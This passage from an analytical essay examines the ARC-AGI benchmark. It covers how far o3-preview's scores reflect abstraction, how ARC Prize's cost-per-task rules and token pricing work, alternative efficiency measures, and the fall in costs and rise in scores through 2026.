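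The difference between o3 and people may be smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules that accompanied correct grids. If we count only correct grids with the intended rule, o3's score falls to about 55%, while the human score lies between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were the intended ones. People also saw coloured pictures instead of numbers, so they could not use the numbering as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people would use it if they saw numbers.

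When o3 received the puzzles as pictures instead and could use Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%. A score based on correct grids can therefore understate how often the model finds the intended abstraction, as well as overstate it.

OpenAI does not allow researchers to inspect o3's internal workings, but a more recent study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), inspected those of other models. The researchers generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each and gave them to the models. The models represented puzzles similarly when they called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even if the rules were otherwise quite different, which is evidence of abstraction across puzzles. But the representations were grouped more by operation than by the broader concepts, such as containment,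 around which the researchers had organised the puzzles.

The best model got 63% of the individual grids right, but solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If its successes were spread at random, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. If it always applied a rule perfectly after finding it, it would have solved all ten on 63%. A model that finds the right rule for 70% of puzzles and then makes a mistake on one grid in ten would get about the same result as the best model did. So could a model that often finds a rule that is only partly right.

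The evidence on whether o3's expensive score showed fluid intelligence is mixed, but most of it suggests that o3 differs from people. The model often found the intended rule, but it used shortcuts more often than people did and failed on large grids that gave people no special trouble.

### Whether it found them economically

Nobody in the dispute argued that o3-preview was economical. Chollet noted that he could pay a person about $5 to solve an ARC task. ARC Prize currently estimates that o3-preview cost $26 per task at the smaller budget and $4,560 at the larger. Pfister and Jud call the method inefficient. Mitchell wanted future tests to limit computing costs or have separate categories for different budgets. Chollet agreed that the cost was too high but expected it to fall quickly.

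High cost does not show that o3 guessed its answers blindly. A program can make up for weaker insight with more search. As the LessWrong commenter pointed out, Deep Blue won at chess by checking 200 million positions a second.

The commenter argued more broadly that this exchange becomes less favourable as the number of possibilities grows. Heavy search worked in chess but not in Go, which has far more possible moves. ARC seemed closer to chess, while scientific research or everyday life might be even less suited to search than Go. If o3 needed hundreds of attempts on small grids, the same method could fail on problems with far more possible solutions. The cost of a score is therefore relevant to how far an ability extends, even for someone who does not consider efficiency part of intelligence.

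### A test of guided and unguided search

The o3 test could not show how much the model's search was guided, because ARC Prize did not run a blind search with the same budget. Researchers could make this comparison with a current model.

A test would need new puzzles whose rules have known lengths, from one step to perhaps eight. The generator that Mondorf and colleagues built could be a starting point, since it writes each puzzle as a program. People would have to check the puzzles, as those researchers did, finding faults in 6.2% of their first batch. Each puzzle should have several test inputs, so that a program that fits the examples by accident is unlikely to pass.

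Three systems would then attempt every puzzle:

- a blind search that tries programs from a fixed library in random order, shortest first
- the same search, with a language model choosing which operations to try first
- the language model alone, writing its own answers

All three would have the same computing budget and submit two answers per test input. The experimenters would repeat the test at several budgets, each double the last.

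With equal computation, the blind search would get far more attempts than the language model. O3-preview's smaller run cost $26 per task, which would buy about 258 days of processor time at the price of the time used by Case and Danger's AlexNot. A computer testing a million programs a second could try 22 trillion in that time. From a library of 100 operations, it could test every program of up to six steps and about a fifth of those with seven. Blind search would therefore be a serious competitor on short rules, so longer rules would be more informative.

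The most useful measurement would be how many more steps each system can handle as its budget grows. If a search has to consider *b* options at each step, multiplying its budget by *R* lets it solve rules that are longer by

log *R* / log *b* steps.

With 100 options at each step, a 171-fold increase adds only about 1.1 steps. If guidance reduces the options to five, the same increase adds about 3.2. The experimenters could estimate *b* for each system from the results, which would measure its guidance directly. This would also work for a language model that never lists its options.

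To find out where the guidance came from, the experimenters could also give the second system the language model's suggestions for a different puzzle of the same length. If the system still did much better than blind search, the model's advantage would come mostly from having learned which operations are common in ARC-style puzzles. If the advantage disappeared, the model must have been using the puzzle's own examples. Half of the puzzles should also use operations that do not appear in any public ARC task, since a model trained on ARC may recognise a familiar rule from the examples without working it out.

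## Cost per task: ARC Prize's rules and what the figure measures

ARC Prize caps the cost of a run on its public leaderboard, publishes each system's cost beside its score, and requires competition entries to run on fixed hardware. It does not lower a system's score for spending more.

### The rules and their dates

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Kaggle entries run offline on one processor for up to 12 hours, and the Grand Prize requires a score of 85% |
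| Mid-2024 | A run for the public leaderboard may cost at most $10,000 |
| December 2024 | ARC Prize must report a cost with every score |
| March 2025 | The leaderboard plots score against cost per task |
| March 2025 | Kaggle entries get about $50 worth of computing |

ARC Prize set the $10,000 limit in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, which announced a second ranking for systems that use the internet and commercial models. It offered to repay up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a new record, and entrants had to pay the rest, which gave them a reason to economise. Moghe and Chin put the cost of Greenblatt's system, which sampled thousands of programs, at around $400 per task. At that rate, 100 tasks would have cost four times the limit. The version on the leaderboard used about a quarter as many programs.

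The leaderboard at first ranked systems on the 400 public tasks and used the 100 semi-private ones as a check, but ARC Prize did not specify whether a single $10,000 limit covered both sets. By December 2024, the leaderboard ranked systems on the semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's current testing policy applies the limit to each run on the semi-private set, which allows an average of $100 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and about $83 on ARC-AGI-2. The limit covers only the cost of running a system, so a developer may spend any amount on training the model beforehand.

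ARC Prize made cost a required part of its reports when it published the o3 results, because the budget for a single model could now vary so much. It described cost as a first approximation to efficiency and expected the field to find a better measure. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) introduced a leaderboard that plots score against cost per task, so readers can judge how much a few extra points are worth. The leaderboard omits systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

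For the 2025 competition, Kaggle gave each entry four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours. ARC Prize's leaderboard page described this as a $50 budget for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. Chollet and colleagues explain that an entry had to solve 240 tasks in those 12 hours, because it ran on the semi-private and private sets together. On the same budget, that is $0.21 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the competition, gives $0.20 for the winning entry. A later version of the leaderboard page mentions strict limits for Kaggle entries but no dollar amount.

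The Grand Prize of $700,000 was for the first open-source entry to reach 85% on the private set within these limits. ARC Prize's competition page also mentions an efficiency of about $2.50 per task. At that price, 240 tasks would cost $600, 12 times the value of the computing Kaggle provided. The figure may be a mistake for $0.25, the cost per task that ARC Prize listed for the 2024 winner, but in either case the hardware limited how much computing an entry could use.

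ARC Prize (2024) called its 85% target "somewhat arbitrary" and said it had considered scores as high as 95% to 100%. The day after the 2024 competition opened, it withdrew a claim that 85% was the average human score on the public evaluation set. Nobody won the Grand Prize in 2025, when the best entry scored 24%.

### ARC Prize's reasons

ARC Prize sets a limit mainly because brute force could otherwise solve the puzzles. When it announced the leaderboard, it said this would not be very expensive for someone with a data centre, but that is true only when the rules are short. A thousand computers, each testing a million programs a second, could try every six-step program from a library of 100 operations in about 17 minutes, but would need almost four months to try every eight-step program.

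In June 2024, ARC Prize also defended its computing limit with a passage from Chollet's 2019 paper about solving difficult tasks with little experience and prior knowledge. That passage concerns the efficient use of information, so it does not by itself justify a limit on processor time. ARC Prize's stronger, practical reason was that Kaggle supplies the hardware, so the competition needed some limit. ARC Prize expected to raise the limit over time, and it doubled the available computing for 2025.

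When ARC-AGI-2 launched, Chollet and colleagues made a more specific claim under the heading "Scale is Not Enough": "Log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2." Log-linear scaling means that each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points.

ARC Prize expected o3-preview to score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the smaller budget and perhaps 15% to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. If the second estimate refers to the larger budget of the December test, the score rises by 1.5 to 2.2 points with each doubling of computation. At that rate, reaching 85% would take at least another 30 doublings, or about a billion times as much computation. This is probably an overestimate, because scores usually rise faster in the middle of the range than near the bottom. But even at three times that rate, it would take ten more doublings and cost millions of dollars per task.

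The claim was therefore reasonable for o3-preview. It is harder to test in general, because ARC Prize said that success would need new methods for adapting at test time or "novel AI systems". Later models have scored far higher, but almost any improved model could count as a novel system.

### One run at three prices

OpenAI did not release o3-preview, so it never had its own price. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and has twice changed the price it uses.

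In December 2024, ARC Prize put the cost of the smaller run on the 400 public tasks at $6,677. A post from the same day by the software developer Simon Willison preserves the figure. The run used 111 million tokens, so that figure comes to about $60 per million tokens, the price of o1. ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price, about $600 per million, on 24 March 2025, and to o3-pro's price, $80 per million, on 10 December 2025.

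The table multiplies each price by the total number of tokens used on the 100 semi-private tasks, which was 33.5 million at the smaller budget and 5.7 billion at the larger one.

| Price per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 6 samples, whole run | 1,024 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | $2,010 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| $600 | $201 | $20,100 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
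| $80 | $27 | $2,680 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

In its table, ARC Prize rounds the current figure for the smaller run down to $26. The model's answers, scores and token count did not change.

News outlets reported the first change as a discovery about the model. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* compared the new figure with the earlier estimate of about $3,400. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, who considered o1-pro the closer comparison to o3 because of the amount of test-time compute involved.

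That reasoning may count some of the computation twice. SemiAnalysis had reported that o1-pro also drew several samples for each answer. If it did, and OpenAI charged only for the tokens of one sample, the high price per token would have had to cover the others. o3-preview's token total already included all its samples, so multiplying that total by o1-pro's price would count the parallel samples both in the number of tokens and in the price of each token. OpenAI has not published enough about either model to settle this.

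The token price also determined whether the result qualified for the leaderboard. In December 2024, ARC Prize ranked the smaller run first because it had cost less than the $10,000 limit. At $600 per million tokens, it would have cost about twice that, and it qualifies only if the price is just under $300 or lower. ARC Prize still seems to have kept the run on its leaderboard in March 2025, since its note at the time listed only the larger run as missing.

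If the ceiling had covered the public and semi-private runs together, even the current price would be too high. The two smaller runs used 144.5 million tokens in total, which cost about $8,700 at $60 per million tokens and $11,560 at $80 per million.

One row of ARC Prize's current table still has the old price. It lists the smaller run on the public tasks at $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million, while the other three rows work out at $80 per million. At $80, the total would be $8,880, or about $22 per task instead of the $167 shown. A reader of the table would conclude that a public task cost six times as much as a semi-private one at the smaller budget, although the public task used fewer tokens.

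Other outdated figures still circulate. The January 2026 version of the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues gives $200 per task for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger. The $200 figure is consistent with the $600 price, but the $20,000 figure is consistent with none of the three prices. It is 100 times the smaller figure, instead of about 170 times.

The ratio between the two runs is the most reliable of these figures because both runs used the same model, so any price per token gives the same ratio. ARC Prize's choice of price affects a claim that the last 12 points cost $4,560 per task, but not a claim that they took about 170 times as much computation.

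### What a person costs

ARC Prize chose dollars because it considered them the most directly comparable measure for people and AI. Tokens and fatigue each apply to only one of the two, but someone who needs a puzzle solved can pay a person to do it or pay to run a model. This comparability is the main reply to most objections to the metric.

The comparison also requires a cost per task for people, which depends as much on accounting as o3's does. For ARC-AGI-1, Chollet reported paying people about $5 per task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize lists $17, based on a fee of $115 to $150 for attending a session and $5 for each task solved. ARC Prize had set the fee to improve attendance, and only 70% of those who registered turned up. It believes the true limit for people is probably between $2 and $5 per task.

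The study's published totals give a similar result. People took part in 515 sessions in a conference room in San Diego, so attendance fees came to between $59,000 and $77,000. They solved 8,277 test inputs, or roughly 6,100 tasks if tasks averaged about 1.35 inputs. That is $10 to $13 in attendance fees per solved task, plus the $5 reward. About 70% of the $17 therefore paid for attendance.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, bases the human cost per task on working time alone. It assumes one to two minutes per task at median wages, which gives $0.30 to $0.60 and implies about $18 an hour. At that wage, an ARC-AGI-1 task, which takes people 30 seconds on average, would cost $0.15. A solved ARC-AGI-2 task, which takes a median of 2.2 minutes, would cost $0.66, or a little over $1 if the time people spent on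 tasks they failed were included.

Depending on the figures we choose, o3-preview's smaller run on ARC-AGI-1 was four times as expensive as a person ($20 against $5) or about 1,300 times as expensive ($201 against $0.15). The model is more expensive under every choice, so we can be confident that it cost more than a person, but not how much more.

ARC Prize's human reference point also combines a group's score with an individual's cost. Its launch table lists a human panel with 100% on ARC-AGI-2 at $17 per task. The 100% means that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each task solved it. If each person costs $17, those two cost $34 per task, before counting anyone who failed. A panel also does not have to choose an answer, so the equivalent for a model would be to count a task as solved if two of its samples were right, even if the system submitted something else.

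The 100% is partly due to how ARC Prize chose the tasks, since it discarded candidates that fewer than two people had solved. The same table lists the average person's score as 60%, also at $17. That score is the better comparison for a single run of a model.

Pay is a poor measure of effort, because the same puzzle takes the same thought in a country where wages are a tenth as high. A defender of the metric can answer that the price of computing is an equally poor measure. Both prices show what it costs a buyer to get the puzzle solved, which is useful for deciding whom or what to hire, but they don't show how hard the solver had to work.

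### Margins, hardware and training

A price per token covers a company's processors, electricity, staff and profit, and it can change while the model stays the same. ARC Prize's policy uses public retail prices rather than a provider's margins or raw costs. Outsiders can check a retail price, but they would have to take a company's word for its internal costs. The retail price is also what a customer pays, whatever the margin is.

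Cost per task is less useful for comparing commercial models with Kaggle entries. The $50 for a Kaggle entry is the approximate value of 48 hours of processor time, at about $1.04 an hour, and includes no margin for a model developer. A dollar therefore probably buys more computation for a Kaggle entry than for a commercial model, which makes the Kaggle entries look more efficient than they are.

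The distortion matters less when costs are far apart. Vahdati and colleagues found that reported costs span five orders of magnitude, from $0.0003 to $44 per task. Even a tenfold error, like the one for o3-preview, would not make the cheapest systems look like the most expensive. But pricing alone may explain a twofold or threefold difference between systems with similar costs.

As token prices fall, the same $10,000 ceiling allows more search. It buys about 17 million tokens at $600 per million and 167 million at $60. ARC Prize has not lowered the ceiling to compensate, so it now does much less to exclude systems that rely on heavy sampling.

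Omitting the cost of training is more serious. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, cost $0.20 per task to run, but that figure excludes the work its developers did to generate hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles for training. If a team spent $100,000 preparing a system for the benchmark and $50 running it on 240 tasks, the preparation would cost about $417 per task, roughly 2,000 times as much as the run.

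This calculation is less informative for a general model. Its developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but people then use the model billions of times for other purposes, so each puzzle's share of the training cost is tiny. The retail price also recovers some of that cost. The figures for people leave out the large cost of their upbringing and schooling, which also prepare them for much more than grid puzzles.

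These replies justify leaving out general training when the question is what an answer costs, but not when it is how much a system learned from little experience, as in Chollet's definition. Practice on similar puzzles can lower a system's rating under that definition even as it improves the system's position on ARC Prize's plot.

### Elapsed time and failed requests

Dollar cost doesn't measure how long someone waits for the answer. At its larger budget, o3-preview used about 57 million tokens per task and finished in 13.8 minutes. Generating the same tokens one after another, at the speed implied by the smaller-budget run, would have cost the same but taken about 22 hours.

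This is an advantage when the aim is to measure computation, because the cost includes work that runs in parallel. For a person waiting for a result, time matters too. ARC Prize now lists both cost and time for the semi-private runs in its table of o3 results. It described efficiency as a matter of speed, cost and tokens together in its analysis of the released o3.

The Kaggle rules limit both elapsed time and hardware. An entry has 12 hours for 240 tasks, an average of three minutes per task, on four processors. This is close to the average of 2.7 minutes that people took per ARC-AGI-2 task, although ARC Prize does not present the match as deliberate.

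The cost per task can also include computation that contributed nothing to the answer. The system Land built for ARC-AGI-2 cost $19.69 per task on the public tasks and $38.99 on the semi-private ones. The semi-private run took place while OpenAI's service was unstable, and the system had to repeat failed requests, which Land considers the likely cause of the higher cost.

Rate limits, timeouts and server errors had already made most requests to GPT-5.2 fail in the first run, where only 2,216 of 14,106 succeeded. Land could not inspect the logs of the semi-private run, which ARC Prize carried out, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The semi-private run also differed in at least one other way. OpenAI's privacy mode did not let the model run code, so Land had to replace several candidate programs, which the model would have tested and revised, with programs written in one go.

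Customers do pay for failed requests, but including that cost makes the figure a misleading measure of the system, because the same solver would have cost less in a less busy week. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so a cost inflated by a bad week can stay on the leaderboard. Publishing a separate total for the tokens from successful requests would largely solve this problem.

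### Tokens, operations, energy and time

Each alternative to dollars avoids some of these problems. The table uses these alternatives to compare o3-preview's smaller run on ARC-AGI-1 with a person doing a typical task.

| Unit | o3-preview, 6 samples, per task | One person, per task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $20 to $201, depending on the price used | $0.15 to $5 | Changes with prices and wages |
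| Tokens | 335,000 | No equivalent | Computation per token differs between models |
| Arithmetic operations | Unpublished | No agreed figure | Requires details that companies keep secret |
| Energy | Unpublished | About 600 joules | Few measurements exist |
| Elapsed time | 1.3 minutes | 30 seconds | Ignores parallel work |

Token counts are the easiest alternative to publish, and the count for o3-preview has not changed since December 2024. They are good for comparing runs of the same model but can mislead when used to compare different models. A model with 100 times as many active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses to produce each token) needs roughly 100 times as much arithmetic per token. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same grid may take more tokens in one model than in another. Programs that search without a language model, such as Case and Danger's AlexNot,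 use no tokens.

Counting arithmetic operations would put AlexNot and o3-preview on the same scale. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter. If o3-preview had 100 billion active parameters, a made-up figure, its smaller run would have needed about 67 quadrillion operations per task. The count would not change when OpenAI changed its prices or bought faster processors. But the companies that run the best models rarely disclose the models' sizes, and Vahdati and colleagues had to rely on community estimates for many of them. There is also no accepted way to count the operations in a human brain.

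Energy use can be measured for both people and machines, and it does not depend on wages. The human brain uses about 20 watts, so 30 seconds of thought takes 600 joules. Vahdati and colleagues use two minutes instead, which gives 2,400 joules. They estimate that AI uses six to seven orders of magnitude more energy but cite no measurement.

Prices offer a check on that claim, since a company is unlikely to sell an answer for much less than the cost of the electricity used to produce it. The survey lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash at $0.17 per ARC-AGI-1 task. If electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, $0.17 buys about 6 million joules, about 2,600 times the human figure. This is an upper limit, because the price also has to cover everything else. Even so, it is hundreds of times below the survey's lowest estimate. The same calculation gives at most 400,000 times the human figure for o3-preview's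 smaller run at the current price. Only the larger run could have used as much energy as the survey claims.

Energy use cannot show whether a system relies on exhaustive search, although the survey concludes from the energy gap that current systems do. A large model may use more energy to produce one well-chosen answer than a small program uses to try a million bad ones.

Time, like dollars, can be measured for both people and machines, but elapsed time depends on how many processors a company is willing to use at once. Processor time avoids this problem and works well when systems run on identical hardware, as in the Kaggle competition. It is less useful when one system runs on a laptop processor and another on specialised chips that do thousands of times as much arithmetic per second.

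Dollars are the only unit in the table with a usable figure for almost every commercial model, competition entry and person, which is a good reason to keep them on the leaderboard, alongside token counts and elapsed time. Readers could use the token counts to recalculate costs when prices change, and the elapsed time to see how much of the work ran in parallel.

### Evaluation with controlled costs

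Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had reached a similar conclusion before the o3 test. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argued that accuracy alone is misleading because calling a model repeatedly can raise it. On a set of programming problems, they compared elaborate published agents with simple strategies such as retrying when a program failed its tests. The simple strategies did about as well, and some of the elaborate agents cost far more.

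A complex ARC system should be compared with plain sampling from the same model at the same cost. Few ARC results include this comparison. Berman's early test compared refinement with plain sampling, but it matched the number of model calls rather than the cost. Kapoor and colleagues also recommended publishing token counts with dollar costs so that readers could apply current prices. ARC Prize's o3 report did this, so readers can easily find the outdated row in its table.

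A larger study from 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and tracked their costs. In most comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy, so spending more on the same model may not improve its results.

Vahdati and colleagues found that only 9 of 80 papers on ARC gave both a cost and a score. Published costs for the same system can also differ. For a program-writing system by Pang that scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, Vahdati and colleagues give a cost of $3.97 per task, while Moghe and Chin give $2.56.

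The survey also fits a line through the systems that do report costs, and finds a gain of about 15 points for every tenfold increase in cost. Between o3-preview's two budgets, the gain was only 5.3 points per tenfold increase. The line compares different systems, and expensive systems often use better models, so it does not show what one system would gain by spending more.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues at Stanford University, divides the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of one correct answer. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $2. The paper also counts human experts as an option, so a model creates economic value on a problem only when it is cheaper than hiring an expert.

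With the o3 test's average scores and current prices, this calculation gives about $35 per correct answer at the smaller budget and $5,200 at the larger. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved 11.8 more tasks, or about $38,000 per additional task.

These averages assume that the whole set runs at one budget. Someone who could tell which answers were wrong would spend the larger budget only on the 24 or so tasks that the smaller run had missed. If the results stayed the same, that would cost about $111,000 instead of $456,000, or about $9,400 for each additional correct answer. A system that writes grids directly cannot reliably tell which of its answers are wrong, but it can use disagreement among its first few samples as a guide. Land's system stops early when its first eight candidates largely agree. On the public tasks, it stopped early on 37 of 167 test inputs and got 36 of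 them right.

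## The fall in cost per task since 2024

In December 2024, o3-preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of about $4,560 per task. Nineteen months later, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 89.0% for two cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Costs on ARC-AGI-2 have also fallen steeply, and in December 2026 four teams passed 85% on its private set with entries that ran offline on Kaggle's hardware.

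### Scores and costs by date

All the scores in the first table come from the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues collected most of those from 2025 and early 2026.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| 2025 | Berman's system with Grok-4 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
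| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| By February 2026 | Land's system | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Gemini 3 Deep Think has the highest score, but it costs about 360 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash and solves only about seven more tasks out of every hundred.

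The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from the semi-private set, except for the two Kaggle winners, which ran on the private set.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | NVARC, Kaggle winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | $77.16 |
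| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, Kaggle winner | 91.25% | Not reported |

Gemini 3 Deep Think nearly doubled its score within a few months, while its cost per task fell by more than 80%. The size of that fall is uncertain because the earlier cost, $77.16, is probably a provisional estimate. ARC Prize marks some costs on its leaderboard as provisional when it has estimated them from the price of Gemini 3 Pro.

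In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues put the cost per task at $0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-1 and $0.30 to $0.60 for a person. These figures contradict their claim that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as a person. DeepSeek V4 Flash has since scored close to the average test-taker's 60% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per task, less than a seventh of their lower figure for a person.

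### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Tufa Labs came second, and the four teams above 85% shared a bonus of $150,000.

Chen also received the first ARC Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the prize would go to the top score whatever it was, because 2026 was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. The award therefore doesn't show that Chen's system reached the 85% target. However, its score of 91.25% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which puts the system above 85% with reasonable confidence.

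Faisal gives no cost per task. In 2025, an entry had a computing budget of about $50 for 240 tasks, and according to Case and Danger, a Kaggle run in 2026 also covered 240 tasks. If the budget was also the same in 2026, Chen's system cost at most $0.21 per task. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a system to each puzzle while it works. Faisal does not explain how Chen's entry combined the two, but other researchers can find out from the winning code, which is open source.

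This result is better evidence of progress than most of the costs in the tables. Kaggle's entries run offline, so no company could have collected the private tasks during earlier tests. If the hardware limit did not change, the extra 67 points did not come from a price cut or a larger number of samples. Some of the gain may have come from openly available models, which teams can start from and which other companies paid to train.

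### From $4,560 to $11.64

GPT-5.2 Pro scored three points more than o3-preview's larger run, at about 1/390 of the cost. Vahdati and colleagues think the cost "likely" fell because GPT-5.2 Pro took fewer samples in parallel, rather than because it reasoned more efficiently. They infer this from o3-preview's two budgets and cite no sample count for GPT-5.2 Pro.

The fall in cost per task came from both fewer samples and a better model. Going from 1,024 samples to six cuts o3-preview's cost from $4,560 to $26, most of the way to GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64, but it also cuts the score to 75.7%, about 15 points below that model's. OpenAI could take fewer samples without losing those points only if each sample had become more likely to be right.

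At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize now uses for o3-preview, GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 per task would buy about 145,000 tokens. That is less than o3-preview used for three samples. If OpenAI charged more than $80 per million for GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens, the model must have used even fewer.

Expensive runs also contain waste that a developer can remove without making the model better at hard puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle, over 1,400 times as many.

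Lower prices are harder to assess because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. The fall in cost per task depends on which of ARC Prize's three estimates we start from. It would be about 290-fold from the first and about 2,900-fold from the second, although the choice of estimate doesn't change what either model did.

Prices do matter for some later models. The newsletter *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent* mentions that OpenAI cut prices by 80% in July 2026, which alone cuts the cost of the same answer to a fifth. But newer models can cost more per token. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens, so the cost per task stayed about the same. On a broader set of tests, the token savings were too small to offset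 the higher price.

The next fall, from $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro to $0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 580-fold, larger than the first. Fewer samples cannot explain most of it, since GPT-5.2 Pro was probably using few already. Even one sample as long as o3-preview's would cost more than two cents unless DeepSeek charged about $0.36 per million tokens or less, which is under 1/200 of the price used for o3-preview. Either DeepSeek's tokens are very cheap, or its answers are much shorter, or both. The model also does well without long reasoning, scoring 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its lowest effort setting, eight points more than o3-preview with six samples.

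### ARC-like puzzles in the training data

Models may have improved because they reason better in general or because they were trained on similar puzzles. As evidence of such training, ARC Prize cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it. In its reasoning, the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. Randomly matching the ten colours to the ten numbers would get both right about once in 90 tries.

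The model was almost certainly trained on ARC material. It could have learned the colours from public tasks and web pages about the benchmark, but knowing them doesn't help much with solving a puzzle. To solve unpublished puzzles more cheaply, a model would need training on puzzles with similar rules. ARC Prize says it does not know how much such training has helped.

The evidence that training on ARC explains the 390-fold fall is weaker still, because it concerns a Google model, while the fall is between two OpenAI models, o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro. o3-preview had also trained on 300 ARC tasks, so training on ARC could explain the fall only if GPT-5.2 Pro had much more of it or benefited more from it.

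In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde, a developer who trains small models on ARC, argues that a model with a general ability to reason would have carried it over from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, but scores collapsed when the second version appeared. They then climbed steadily for models with extensive training in reasoning, while models without it stayed in single digits. Vakde concludes that companies are teaching their models to solve ARC puzzles, probably with large amounts of synthetic data.

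Even a general reasoner would show some of that drop, because ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take more steps. Vahdati and colleagues put the average solution at 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. If GPT-5.2 Pro has the same chance of success at every step, its 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 implies a chance of about 93% per step and a score of about 81% on ARC-AGI-2, but it scored 54.2%.

Extra steps therefore explain only about a quarter of the drop. The rest fits Vakde's view that the older puzzles were more familiar, but it also fits the designers' aim of making individual steps harder, for instance with rules that depend on context. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, the same calculation predicts 92%, but the model scored 84.6%. The gap between predicted and actual scores is much smaller for newer models, which could mean that they reason more generally or that their training now includes puzzles like those in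 ARC-AGI-2.

Moghe and Chin tested a model without training aimed at the benchmark, though some public tasks may have leaked into its data. With its reasoning mode switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 15.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one try and 67.25% with their full system, at $0.62 per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores far higher at a thirtieth of the cost. That gap reflects both the reasoning mode and everything else DeepSeek changed between the two models, so it doesn't measure how much practice on ARC-like tasks helps.

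A direct test would run old and new models, at the same cost per task, on puzzles with unfamiliar operations. If the newer models lost most of their lead on those puzzles, practice would be the main explanation.

### Was efficiency waiting for new ideas?

In its December 2025 analysis, ARC Prize wrote that accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, while "the efficiency gap remains bottlenecked by science and ideas." Poetiq's system then had the best verified score and cost about 150 times as much per task as the best Kaggle entry.

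The claim about accuracy was correct. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, just short of the Grand Prize target, but its cost exceeded the budget of any Kaggle entry.

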